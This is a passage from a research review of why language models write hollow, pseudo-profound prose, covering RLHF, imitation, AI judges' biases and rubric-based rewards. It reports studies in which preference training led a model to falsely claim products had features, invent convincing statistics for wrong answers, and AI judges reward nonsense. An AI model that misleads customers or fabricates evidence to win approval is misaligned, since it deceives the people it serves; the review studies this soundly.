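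The main test was a simulated shop in which the assistant could see the products' features and the customer could see only their prices. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3 8B claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the product information didn't mention the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). According to *Machine Bullshit*, RLHF reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what was true.

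This result resembles what the training-signal explanation predicts for depth. The model still had the relevant information, but training had changed what it wrote. The task was much easier than having an insight, though, because the product information was in the prompt. The measure of belief was also crude, since it came from the probability of the first token in the model's multiple-choice answer.

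The results for empty rhetoric are more relevant to hollow writing. *Machine Bullshit* defines empty rhetoric as fluent, superficially persuasive text without substance, and compares it to the pseudo-profound sentences that Pennycook studied. RLHF increased empty rhetoric on all three sets of requests.

| Requests | Reported increase in empty rhetoric |
|---|---|
| Shopping advice (Marketplace) | 39.8% |
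| Recommendations and advice in 100 assistant roles (BullshitEval) | 9.4% |
| Political opinions, conspiracy theories and human rights (Political Neutrality) | 6.1% |

In one example, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before RLHF, the model wrote that the information for two of the televisions didn't specify the screen type. Afterwards, it wrote that the same two could potentially deliver "superior picture quality with deeper blacks, more vibrant colors". The second answer is livelier but less useful. However, it is sales talk, as is the paper's own illustration of empty rhetoric, about a red car that combines "style, charm, and adventure". More writing of this kind doesn't necessarily mean more solemn sentences about grief.

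The experiment is weak evidence about human raters because a language model supplied the preferences. The RLHF models came from earlier work by Liang and colleagues, who used a larger model, Llama-3.1 70B, to simulate customers comparing answers. The results show that training on a simulated customer's approval can increase empty rhetoric. Whether people's approval would do the same depends on how well the simulation matched them.

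The labels, which came from o3-mini, are also uncertain. For the empty rhetoric label, o3-mini matched the majority of human raters on only 70% of answers, and those raters barely agreed with one another. Labels with this many errors can still reveal a large change, but they would be a poor basis for judging a single passage.

Empty rhetoric might survive even when developers have better feedback. *Machine Bullshit* estimated how much each kind of bullshit reduced the benefit users got from their purchases, where a product without the required feature scored −1 and the cheapest product with it scored 1. After RLHF, paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, reduced the benefit by 0.89, while empty rhetoric did not significantly reduce it. A developer who scored answers by how purchases turned out would have a strong reason to discourage paltering but no reason to discourage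 empty rhetoric.

The prompt can matter as much as the training. When *Machine Bullshit* added a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to political questions, the share of answers with empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36% for Llama-3.3 70B and from 9% to 32% for Gemini 1.5, with no further training. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason before it answered also increased its empty rhetoric on BullshitEval by 20.9%.

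The experiment by Wen and colleagues is older, but it used human choices in training and human readers afterwards. They trained Llama-2 7B to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and to argue for its answers. Each question had two options, and the researchers knew which was right. They then applied RLHF with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on choices made by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers.

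After RLHF, human readers' approval rate rose by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the second, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. Wen and colleagues gave the readers three minutes for each question and paid them $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

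Time pressure on raters can't fully explain this. The people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, yet both reward models made the language model's wrong answers more convincing by about the same amount. The readers who accepted those answers did have a time limit, and they might have caught more errors with more time.

Wen and colleagues found that before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. It also made up evidence, some of it nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, a reader cited its invented statistics as a reason to agree. When the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it answered correctly more often and misled readers far less often when it was wrong.

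None of these arguments was pseudo-profound, because a claim with false statistics is clear enough to be wrong. But the experiment shows, with real readers, that training can improve the appearance of a quality without improving the quality itself. If this happens when readers could find the right answer in a passage, it is at least as plausible when no passage contains the answer. Wen and colleagues didn't test essays or stories, though, so it is an inference that training can also reward empty writing that seems deep.

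Preference training doesn't always strengthen what it aims at. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions and reported their opinions before and after. Some texts came from a model that had learned persuasion by imitating arguments. Others came from a model that had the same training and then learned from pairs of arguments in which one had changed people's minds more than the other. The second model's texts did not change opinions detectably more than the first's (d = 0.03, p = .807).

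Dalmiere and colleagues measured only changes of opinion, not whether any stage made the writing emptier or grander. They also took the pairs from the same collection of arguments that the model had already imitated, which may have left little to learn, and they warn that finding no difference doesn't prove there is none. Still, their result is a reason to be cautious about the worked example, in which a modest preference transforms the writing, because a real model may change much less than the formula allows.

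### A habit learned from people

Another possible cause is imitation. If a base model already writes some hollow text because people do, preference training may only amplify that tendency.

Turpin and colleagues also studied a likely source, the art-world prose that critics call International Art English. It turns adjectives into nouns ("potentiality") and uses spatial metaphors that are hard to picture. A research assistant collected 30 examples from exhibition descriptions, essays by art historians and similar sources. Another 200 students gave these an average profundity rating of 2.81, slightly below the 3.07 they gave randomly generated sentences. Students who rated the art statements highly tended to rate the random sentences highly too (r = .69), but their ratings of the art statements were almost uncorrelated with their ratings of motivational quotations (r = .03).

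Turpin and colleagues conclude that readers perceive the two kinds of text similarly. The art prose may still have meaning, since nobody tried to paraphrase it and a specialist might find a meaning that students miss. But the result does show that before chatbots existed, people were already writing in a style with much the same effect as randomly generated pseudo-profound text. A model could have learned that style from art catalogues, and similar habits from sermons, advertisements and self-help books.

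A model could also learn to sound deep from the example answers it is trained to imitate. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers' opinions (d = 0.30) without any preference training. Imitating grand answers might make a model's writing grander in the same way. If the people who write example answers think a request about grief calls for solemn abstractions, a model can pick up the habit before raters compare any of its answers.

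The experiments on RLHF don't rule out these causes. Before RLHF, Wen's model already made up evidence, and the assistant in *Machine Bullshit* already made some false claims. That assistant was probably not a base model either, because its pre-RLHF answers open with lines like "I'd be happy to help you with that!" Earlier post-training may have given it some of its habits. Llama-2 rated hollow statements higher with RLHF than without it, but that result doesn't show whether RLHF changed its writing.

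Because preference training multiplies the odds, its effect depends on how much hollow text the model wrote to begin with. With the same raters and the same β as in the main example, the results are:

| Hollow answers before preference training | Hollow answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 75% |
| 20% | 94% |

Assigning each cause a percentage of the blame can therefore be misleading. Suppose a model trained on better books would have started with 1% hollow answers instead of 20%. With the same raters, 37% of its answers would end up hollow. If the raters had no preference, the figure would stay at 1% with the better books and 20% with the original ones. The raters' preference thus adds 74 percentage points with the original books (from 20% to 94%) but only 36 with the better ones (from 1% to 37%).

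Odds give a more stable comparison. In this example, the original books multiply the odds of a hollow answer by about 25, and the raters' preference multiplies them by about 58, whether or not the other cause is present. To measure each cause's contribution, researchers should therefore compare how much the odds change at each stage, though real training may not follow the formula closely enough to keep the two effects separate.

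### Data that could apportion the blame

The most useful data would come from a single model at each stage of its training. Researchers could give the same 200 writing tasks to the base model, the version trained on example answers and the version with preference training. Readers who didn't know which version had written a text would then try to paraphrase it and say what would count against its claims. The pattern of results across the three versions would suggest a cause.

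| Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Most likely source of hollow text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 50% | Human text in the original training |
| 5% | 55% | 58% | The example answers |
| 20% | 21% | 90% | Preference training, amplifying an existing habit |
| 1% | 1% | 60% | Mainly preference training |

Since a base model may not follow requests, all three versions should continue the same openings, taken from several kinds of writing. Having people continue them too would show whether the base model produces hollow text at the same rate as people. If both rates are 20%, for example, imitation is enough to explain the base model's hollow text.

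Researchers could use the preference data to check what raters reward. Readers with plenty of time could find 1,000 pairs in which one answer is deep and the other hollow, and researchers could check which one the original rater chose. The answers in each pair would need to be similar in length and layout, since raters might otherwise choose hollow answers only because they are longer. If raters chose the hollow answer 600 times, the 95% interval for how often they prefer it would run from about 57% to 63%. With β = 0.1 and a starting share of 20%, the formula would predict a final share of between 81% and 98%. If the trained model's actual share were far lower, the training had probably stopped short of the optimum, or the reward model hadn't learned the raters' preference.

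A control could separate the raters' influence from the effects of further training in general. The developer would train one copy of the model on the real choices and another on the same pairs with the choices shuffled at random. Something in the raters' choices would be the cause if only the first copy's writing became more hollow, but not if both copies changed by the same amount.

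## Do AI judges reward hollow writing?

When developers use an AI judge to choose between answers during training, the model learns to write what the judge scores highly. If the judge scores grand but empty sentences above insights, training will make such sentences more common.

Human raters make such mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones. One rater may like solemn abstractions and another may dislike them, so their tastes partly cancel out over many comparisons. A single AI judge applies the same preferences to every comparison. Developers may also use one of their own models to judge its successor, and if both models miss the same flaws, the scores won't reveal them.

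### Heilig's experiments

To explain GPT-5's fiction, Heilig conjectured in August 2025 that OpenAI had optimised the model to write what other language models would rate highly rather than what people would find coherent. Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did rate GPT-5's prose as literature. That fits the conjecture, but the conjecture remains unconfirmed, because AI judges might rate this kind of prose highly even if OpenAI had never used their ratings of fiction in training.

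Another possible cause is the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable word. In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user blames a high temperature for "light nonsense" in fiction, and says that setting it to zero on a related model, GPT-5-chat, seemed to fix most of the problems. This is one person's impression of two different models, but the explanation is easy to test. If the strange phrases disappear when the same model runs at a low temperature, they are less likely to come from a preference learned from AI judges.

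It is also unclear whether people dislike GPT-5's fiction in general. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, a newsletter post, describes a blind test with eight short stories on one subject, four by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence and three other established authors, and four by GPT-5. The post claims that three in four readers preferred the AI, but this would need checking against the votes. Even if the figure is right, the AI's stories may still contain hollow sentences, because readers can enjoy a story despite them.

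Heilig's later study, which The Star reported in March 2026, tested whether GPT models overrate nonsense. He began with three plain sentences in which a man walks along a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of ten. The models gave a high rating to one of the most extreme versions, which began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and found that they consistently rated nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on.

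The result with reasoning matters because GPT-4 could answer only with a single number in the earlier rating experiment. Heilig's models could reason about what a sentence meant before scoring it, and they still rated the nonsense highly. But the study had not been peer reviewed, and The Star's article doesn't include the scores or the controls, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is.

The choice of starting text also matters, because three flat sentences about a man in the rain are easy to outscore. When Moëll simplified famous passages in every way at once, their scores from the two models he tested all fell to between 2 and 5 out of ten. Heilig's models might therefore reward any departure from flat prose, whether or not it makes sense. To rule this out, Heilig would need to test a version that is as literary as the nonsense but has a meaning, such as "Rain beaded on the surveillance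 camera, and the man slowed down, the way innocent people walk." If GPT-5.4 rated the nonsense above that, a preference for imagery could not explain the result.

Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the models' rating of it. This is harder to defend as a matter of taste. Someone can sincerely enjoy "eschaton pooling in existential void" in a poem, but the phrase doesn't affect whether an argument is sound.

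After Heilig published a similar experiment in August, GPT began to label some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI noticed his work and modified the chatbot to recognise the phrases. They might also have reached the model through ordinary training on web pages. Either way, a model that recognises published examples may still overrate new ones, so later tests should use unpublished phrases.

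Henry Shevlin, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the study, told AFP that nonsense can short-circuit an AI's rational judgement, but that he wasn't sure people are so different. He expects almost all forms of intelligence to have blind spots. Research on people partly supports him. Students found randomly generated sentences somewhat profound, and empty titles made abstract art seem deeper to them. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) similarly treats bias about who wrote a text as affecting both people and AI when they judge literary style.

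We can't tell how similar the blind spots are unless human readers judge Heilig's texts under the same instructions. Even a shared blind spot can do more harm in a model than in a person, because one model may make millions of judgements that nobody checks. Shevlin warns that processes with little human oversight could be left "ripe for exploitation", and gives the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

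### What AI judges get right and wrong

AI judges do well on some tasks. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated how positive or how toxic sentences were on a scale from 1 to 7, and with a typical prompt their average ratings were 0.11 points away from people's. In a second task, the models saw a difficult question with its correct answer and judged whether another model had answered it correctly. They were right 96.5% of the time, and reducing the amount of reasoning made no difference.

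That second figure somewhat overstates how well the judges did. For 553 of the 600 questions, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the verdict given by at least 90% of their judge set-ups as correct, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

Both tasks are also easier than judging depth. People largely agree about whether a sentence is positive (0.86 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and fairly often about whether it is toxic (0.68). The judges were less reliable on toxicity, where people agreed less. How lenient the judges were also depended on the prompt and the model. With a detailed prompt, the share of their errors that came from accepting wrong answers fell by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models could change it by up to 56.1 points.

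*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) summarises earlier research on biases in AI judges. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, regardless of its content. They also favour longer answers, their own writing and the writing of related models. Some of their apparent preference for their own writing seems to be a preference for text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Their judgements of creative writing agree poorly with those of professional writers.

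Two of these biases could encourage hollow text. A judge that favours length rewards padding, and one that favours predictable text rewards clichés, as typicality bias in human raters does. Developers could measure these biases by comparing a judge's ratings with people's, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis in which fewer than 8% of studies that used an AI judge on generated text explicitly checked it against human judgement.

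### Following a writer and a judge through training

If post-training makes a model write more predictably and also makes it score predictable writing higher when it acts as a judge, the two changes could reinforce each other. A model that learned to write more originally would then get lower scores. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have published a version from each stage of training. Both families have a base model, a version trained on example answers and a version trained on preferences with DPO. OLMo-2 also has a final version trained on tasks with checkable answers.

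Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. To measure predictability, Nik Khah and Bahreini gave each story to another model, one token at a time, and recorded the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. A story's surprise score is

surprise = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where n is the number of tokens. A lower score means a more predictable story. The base model of Zephyr wrote stories that averaged 2.105 when OLMo-2's base model read them. After training on example answers, the average fell to 1.581. In more familiar terms, the typical probability of the next token (the geometric mean) rose from about 12% to about 21%. OLMo-2's stories became more predictable too, by 9.2%.

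Nearly all of this change came from training on the example answers. After preference training, the stories were slightly less predictable to the outside model than before, but even more predictable to each family's own trained model. So imitation can narrow a model's writing before anyone compares two answers, and judges' preferences aren't needed to explain this part of the change.

Every version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Instead of asking for a written verdict, which base models often can't give, Nik Khah and Bahreini read off the probability that each model gave to "A" or "B" as the next token, and averaged the results over both orders. They then estimated

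p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in the logarithm of length)

where p is the probability of choosing the first story. A negative b means that the judge favours the more predictable story.

When judges were asked which story was better, b went from −0.057 for OLMo-2's base model to −0.069 for its final version. The stories in an average pair differed in surprise by 0.40, so the judge's lean towards the more predictable story grew from about 2.3 percentage points to about 2.8. For Zephyr, b was slightly positive and increased, so its judges leaned, if anything, towards the less predictable story.

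The estimates are rough because the study used only ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate that the lean could have grown by up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the widest pairs. Such small changes in a judge could still matter when a model is trained on its choices. If a judge with no preference shifted by 2.7 points, it would choose the predictable story 52.7% of the time. Under the standard formula for preference training with β = 0.1, optimising for those choices would roughly triple the odds of a predictable story. The study makes a strong feedback loop unlikely in these model families, but doesn't exclude a weak one.

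Training had a clearer effect on the word "creative". As a competence check, each judge was given 60 pairs, each containing an intact story and the same words in random order. The table shows how often each judge chose the intact story.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after example answers | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | 47% | 98% |
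| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after preference training | 40% | 98% |

The trained versions of OLMo-2 mostly answered "A" whichever story came first, so they scored close to chance. Zephyr, after training on example answers, chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", which would favor a story with its words in random order. They had worded the other question ungrammatically, as "The more better response", but the two judges they retested with correct wording did as well or nearly as well.

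The same model could therefore distinguish a story from scrambled words when asked one question but not when asked another. It is hard to explain this by saying the model doesn't understand something as basic as whether a text is a story. The training-signal explanation fits better, because the score doesn't reflect an ability the model has. A developer who trained a writing model on that judge's creativity judgments would reward nonsense, while one who asked the judge which story was better might avoid doing so. Heilig asked GPT models to judge literary quality, and a useful follow-up would be to ask the same models which of two texts makes more sense.

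However, passing this check doesn't mean a judge can detect hollow writing. "Grief is the silent architecture of becoming" is grammatical, and a judge that rates any sentence above a scrambled version of it could still rate this one as profound. The judges also did poorly on a slightly harder test. When they compared two stories, one of which was written for a different prompt, they chose the story that matched the prompt between 50% and 70% of the time.

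The study also can't show whether judges would prefer a predictable story to a surprising one of equal quality, because the two stories in each pair came from different stages of training. A judge that favored later-stage writing for some other reason would give the same results. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build better pairs by using only Zephyr's final version to generate the stories. They first asked it for stories that it would write less than 10% of the time. These stories were no less predictable and were full of apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms, which suggests that asking for originality can produce melodrama.

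Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that hasn't existed for centuries, and a character asks how it can be missing from the map. When Nik Khah and Bahreini read four pairs without knowing which story was which, they gave the high-temperature stories 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence and the ordinary ones 5 each. This makes the forum user's guess about GPT-5 more plausible, although Zephyr is a much smaller model. A judge that scores predictable stories higher may also sometimes be doing so just because the less predictable ones are incoherent.

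### Sixty pairs of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares AI judges with human readers. A shorter paper, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models? Depends on Who's Judging* (2026), reports the same study, with the same 60 pairs of stories, seven readers and 2,520 judgements, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

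The psychological depth scale covers how authentic and engaging a story is, how much empathy and emotion it arouses, and how complex its narrative is. It doesn't measure whether the story conveys an insight. An empty story could do well on some of these measures, such as emotion, which is an effect on the reader. The study is still useful for seeing whether AI judges share people's taste when there is no right answer.

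The researchers took 20 story premises, mostly from a Reddit forum for writers. For each premise, they compared a story by a model trained to reason at length with one by a model without that training. They paired GPT-5, at two levels of reasoning, with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The readers were students of English and psychology who didn't know which model had written which story. The AI judge combined several set-ups of Llama and Qwen models. The researchers chose these set-ups by how closely their ratings matched people's on 97 older stories, where the correlation was about 0.64.

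| Pair | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the AI judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (normal reasoning) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (more reasoning) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The readers' agreement was only 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance. One chose the reasoning models 80% of the time and another 36.7%. They probably weren't choosing at random, though, because they agreed unanimously on a few pairs, sometimes for the reasoning model and sometimes against it, and each reader's choices followed fairly consistent priorities.

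The two papers differ on whether readers preferred GPT-5. For the first row, the shorter paper gives a 95% interval of 52.6% to 69.5%, which excludes an even split, while the longer paper's interval of 43.4% to 77.5% includes it. The wider interval is more credible because the votes came from only seven people reading 20 pairs. The narrower one barely accounts for this, since treating all 140 votes as independent would give about 52% to 68%.

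The effect of reasoning on fiction is uncertain. Readers said R1's stories provoked more emotion than V3's (61.4% of votes), but they tended to find them less engaging (39.3%) and didn't prefer them overall. GPT-5's share of votes was 2.9 points higher when it did about one and a half times as much reasoning, a difference far too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. The models also differ in more than reasoning. Even R1 and V3, which share a base model, were then trained on different data with different rewards.

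Readers chose the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time and the AI judge chose it 98.3% of the time, but this gap exaggerates how much they disagreed. If every reader had a 55% chance of choosing the reasoning model's story in every pair, that story would be slightly better by readers' standards each time, and a judge that always chose it would always be right. This defence of the judge is weaker for DeepSeek than for GPT-5. Readers leaned towards DeepSeek's V3, but the judge chose its reasoning model, R1, in 19 of 20 pairs, and the judge's choices matched the readers' overall preferences only 30% of the time.

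Even if an AI judge were right about every slight advantage, it would give a writer a much stronger incentive than readers do. Readers chose the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.552/0.448), or about 0.21, in the Bradley–Terry formula. The AI judge chose them in 59 of 60 pairs, which corresponds to a gap of ln 59, or about 4.1. A reward model trained on the judge's choices would push a writer towards those stories about twenty times as hard as one trained on the readers' votes.

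The researchers looked for surface features that might explain the judge's choices. Stories with shorter sentences got higher scores for engagement (r = −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But readers also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences (r = −0.59), so people and AI judges could share this preference. Sentence length also can't explain the judge's preference for R1, whose sentences were about as long as V3's. Familiarity doesn't seem to be the cause, since the reasoning models' stories were harder for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judge models, to predict.

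All five set-ups of the AI judge favoured the reasoning models, so checking them against one another would not have revealed a problem. A single judge can be just as consistent across runs, as DeepSeek R1 was in Moëll's study when it gave four of the five literary texts the same score every time. Such consistency doesn't show that the scores measure what a developer wants, even though it makes a judge look reliable. The match with people's ratings of older stories didn't show this either, because those stories differed widely in quality. A judge that can tell good stories from bad ones may be unable to separate two of similar quality.

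### A Polish legal examination

Readers of fiction can always disagree, so it helps to look at a task where experts can identify mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in a case that neither it nor the researchers had seen before. The official examiners marked the drafts, and then GPT-4o marked them using criteria from the examiners' documents and a copy of the correct legal analysis.

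| Draft by | Substance, out of 90: examiners | Substance: AI judge | Language, out of 10: examiners | Language: AI judge | Total: examiners | Total: AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the examiners failed all three drafts and GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. They disagreed most about the use of legal provisions. The examiners gave every draft 0 out of 30, because the models had cited articles that don't exist, misapplied real ones or merely repeated those in the case file. GPT-4o gave every draft 28. Its language scores for the two stronger models were within a point of the examiners' scores.

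GPT-4o marked the drafts generously, but it also narrowed the gaps between them and changed their order. The examiners put GPT-4.1 29 marks ahead of Bielik, while GPT-4o put it only 3 ahead. GPT-4o also gave its highest mark to Claude's draft, which the examiners had placed second. If it had simply added 50 marks to every draft, the order and the gaps would have survived, and a model trained on its marks would still have learned what the examiners valued. With the marks it actually gave, a model would get little more reward for a draft that got some of the law right than for one that contained almost no legal reasoning.

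This evidence comes from one judge model, since overtaken by stronger ones, marking three texts in one field. None of the drafts was pseudo-profound, but they resembled hollow writing in that they had the form of a legal judgment without the reasoning. Karp and colleagues report that even the examiners found them convincing at first glance, then changed their minds when they read more closely. A rater with only a minute might have kept the first impression.

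Both explanations for hollow writing could also apply here. GPT-4o was given the correct analysis, but it may not have understood the law well enough to apply that analysis to somebody else's draft. If so, the judge's lack of understanding would produce a poor training signal, and a writer capable of much better work would get almost no reward for it. To find out whether GPT-4o lacked the ability or only failed to use it, Karp and colleagues could ask it, one citation at a time, whether the article exists, what it says and whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

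## What happens to the writing when the training signal changes?

If models write hollow text because of the scores used in training, better scores should lead to better writing. Researchers have trained models using editors' corrections, novelists' books and detailed marking schemes. Readers mostly preferred the results, but none of the researchers asked them whether the writing had become deeper.

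### Editors' corrections

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and then edited by trained writers. The edits dealt with faults such as clichés, redundancy and a lack of subtext. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs to predict which version was better and how each would score out of ten.

General-purpose models were poor at matching the human raters' judgments. Across five sets of comparisons, 4,729 in all, GPT-4o agreed with the raters 40.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 reached 64.3%, and the best new reward model 74.3%. In one example, a language model preferred its own version of a scene to the original by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in 2022. Ernaux describes a restaurant that treated her party with contempt because they weren't chic customers. The model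 praised the emotional depth of its own version, in which the narrator announces that this was the moment when social class became visible to her, "manifested in a pot of yogurt".

The researchers trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to edit, using the writers' corrections as examples, and had them produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. They then used the reward model to pick the best version of each draft, not to train a writer. Nine professional writers ranked the overall quality of the original draft, a random edit and the reward model's pick. With 1 as the best rank, the original draft averaged 2.26, the random edit 2.09 and the reward model's pick 1.58.

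Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing well among the edits. The models could already write better paragraphs some of the time, as the training-signal explanation assumes, but they needed an accurate score to identify those paragraphs. The score was still far from perfect. An individual writer agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time when two versions' scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

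Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried to separate poor phrasing from a lack of things to say. They gave models either a 30-word summary of a passage or a description of 150 to 200 words that supplied most of its content. With the short summary, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6, against 8.9 for award-winning authors. With the long description, the newest models scored about 7.0, while creative writing students given the same description scored 8.6. Supplying the content seems to help, but not enough for the models to match the students.

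However, these passages were scored by a reward model, not by people. The researchers had retrained the model on 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all marked 10 out of 10, and it may simply have learned to recognise human literary prose. The earlier version chose correctly in 99.8% of pairs in one set that compared human text with AI text, but in only 67.3% of pairs where people had written both.

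### Novelists' books

In a second study, models learned directly from the work of admired writers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors. Each copy learned to reproduce an excerpt from a description of what happens in it.

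The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Nobody judged their own work. The study reports its results as odds ratios, which can look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one:

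odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]²

After training, the expert readers chose the AI passage for style about 74% of the time. This percentage comes from the odds ratio of 8.16, whose square root, about 2.86, gives the odds of choosing the AI passage. The table converts all the ratios in this way.

| Readers and question | AI passage chosen, instructions only | AI passage chosen, after training on the author's books |
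|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The experts went from clearly preferring human writing to slightly preferring the AI's. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages before this training and 3% afterwards. The figures from before the training average over three models and 50 authors, while the later ones come from GPT-4o and 30 authors, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

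This is strong evidence that a change in training can transform a model's prose, but weak evidence about depth. Both the models and the human writers worked from instructions that described in detail the content of a passage by the original author, so any insight in what they wrote probably came from that author. The models showed that they could phrase given material well, which someone with nothing to say about a subject could also learn to do.

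The experts chose the AI passage for style 74% of the time but for quality only 58%, so they didn't always think the closer imitation was better writing.

### Marking schemes as rewards

A developer who wants to reward more than a general impression can use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge scores one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward:

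r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s₁ is the score on the first criterion and w₁ is its weight. Suppose a rubric gives style a weight of 0.8 and insight 0.2. A polished but hollow essay that scores 9 for style and 2 for insight gets 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. A plain essay with a real insight that scores 5 for style and 9 for insight gets 5.8. The second essay scores higher overall only if the weight on insight exceeds 4/11, or about 36%. A rubric can therefore include insight and still mostly reward polish. The rubric also helps only if the judge can score insight accurately.

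Several recent projects train writing models on such rewards. *POLARIS* (2026) uses a strong AI judge that scores stories on separate dimensions and cites evidence from the text. *Writer-R1* (2026) divides the total points earned across all criteria by the maximum possible. For philosophical writing, *StoicLLM* (2026) separates content from style, with six criteria for Stoic ideas such as "Rational Self-Governance" and two for sounding like Seneca or Epictetus. A high content score would show that an answer expresses Stoic doctrine, but a familiar statement of that doctrine could score as high as a new insight.

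Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) almost state the training-signal explanation outright in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They assert that standard reinforcement learning is enough to train superhuman writing, but fails because reward models score expert writing too low and "slop" too high. When they asked GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 to compare sections of academic papers with AI replacements, the models preferred the AI version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. With an ordinary AI-written rubric, the AI version won every time.

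They then looked for better rubrics. A model wrote a rubric, a judge used it to score expert and AI text, and a second model revised the instructions for writing rubrics so that the experts would score higher. On papers not used in this process, the experts scored 4.2 points below the AI at first and up to 2.76 points above it by the end. The first rubrics were checklists of everything in a paper, so they rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper. The later ones rewarded economy and careful selection.

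To test whether such a rubric merely detects human text, Li and colleagues sorted human papers by writing quality. The best papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poor ones by 0.37. Since people wrote all of these papers, the differences between the three groups must reflect something besides human authorship.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, on rubrics of this kind for three tasks. In the table, human text scores 10 by definition.

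| Task | What the model had to work from | Before | After | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a missing section of a paper | The rest of the paper | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
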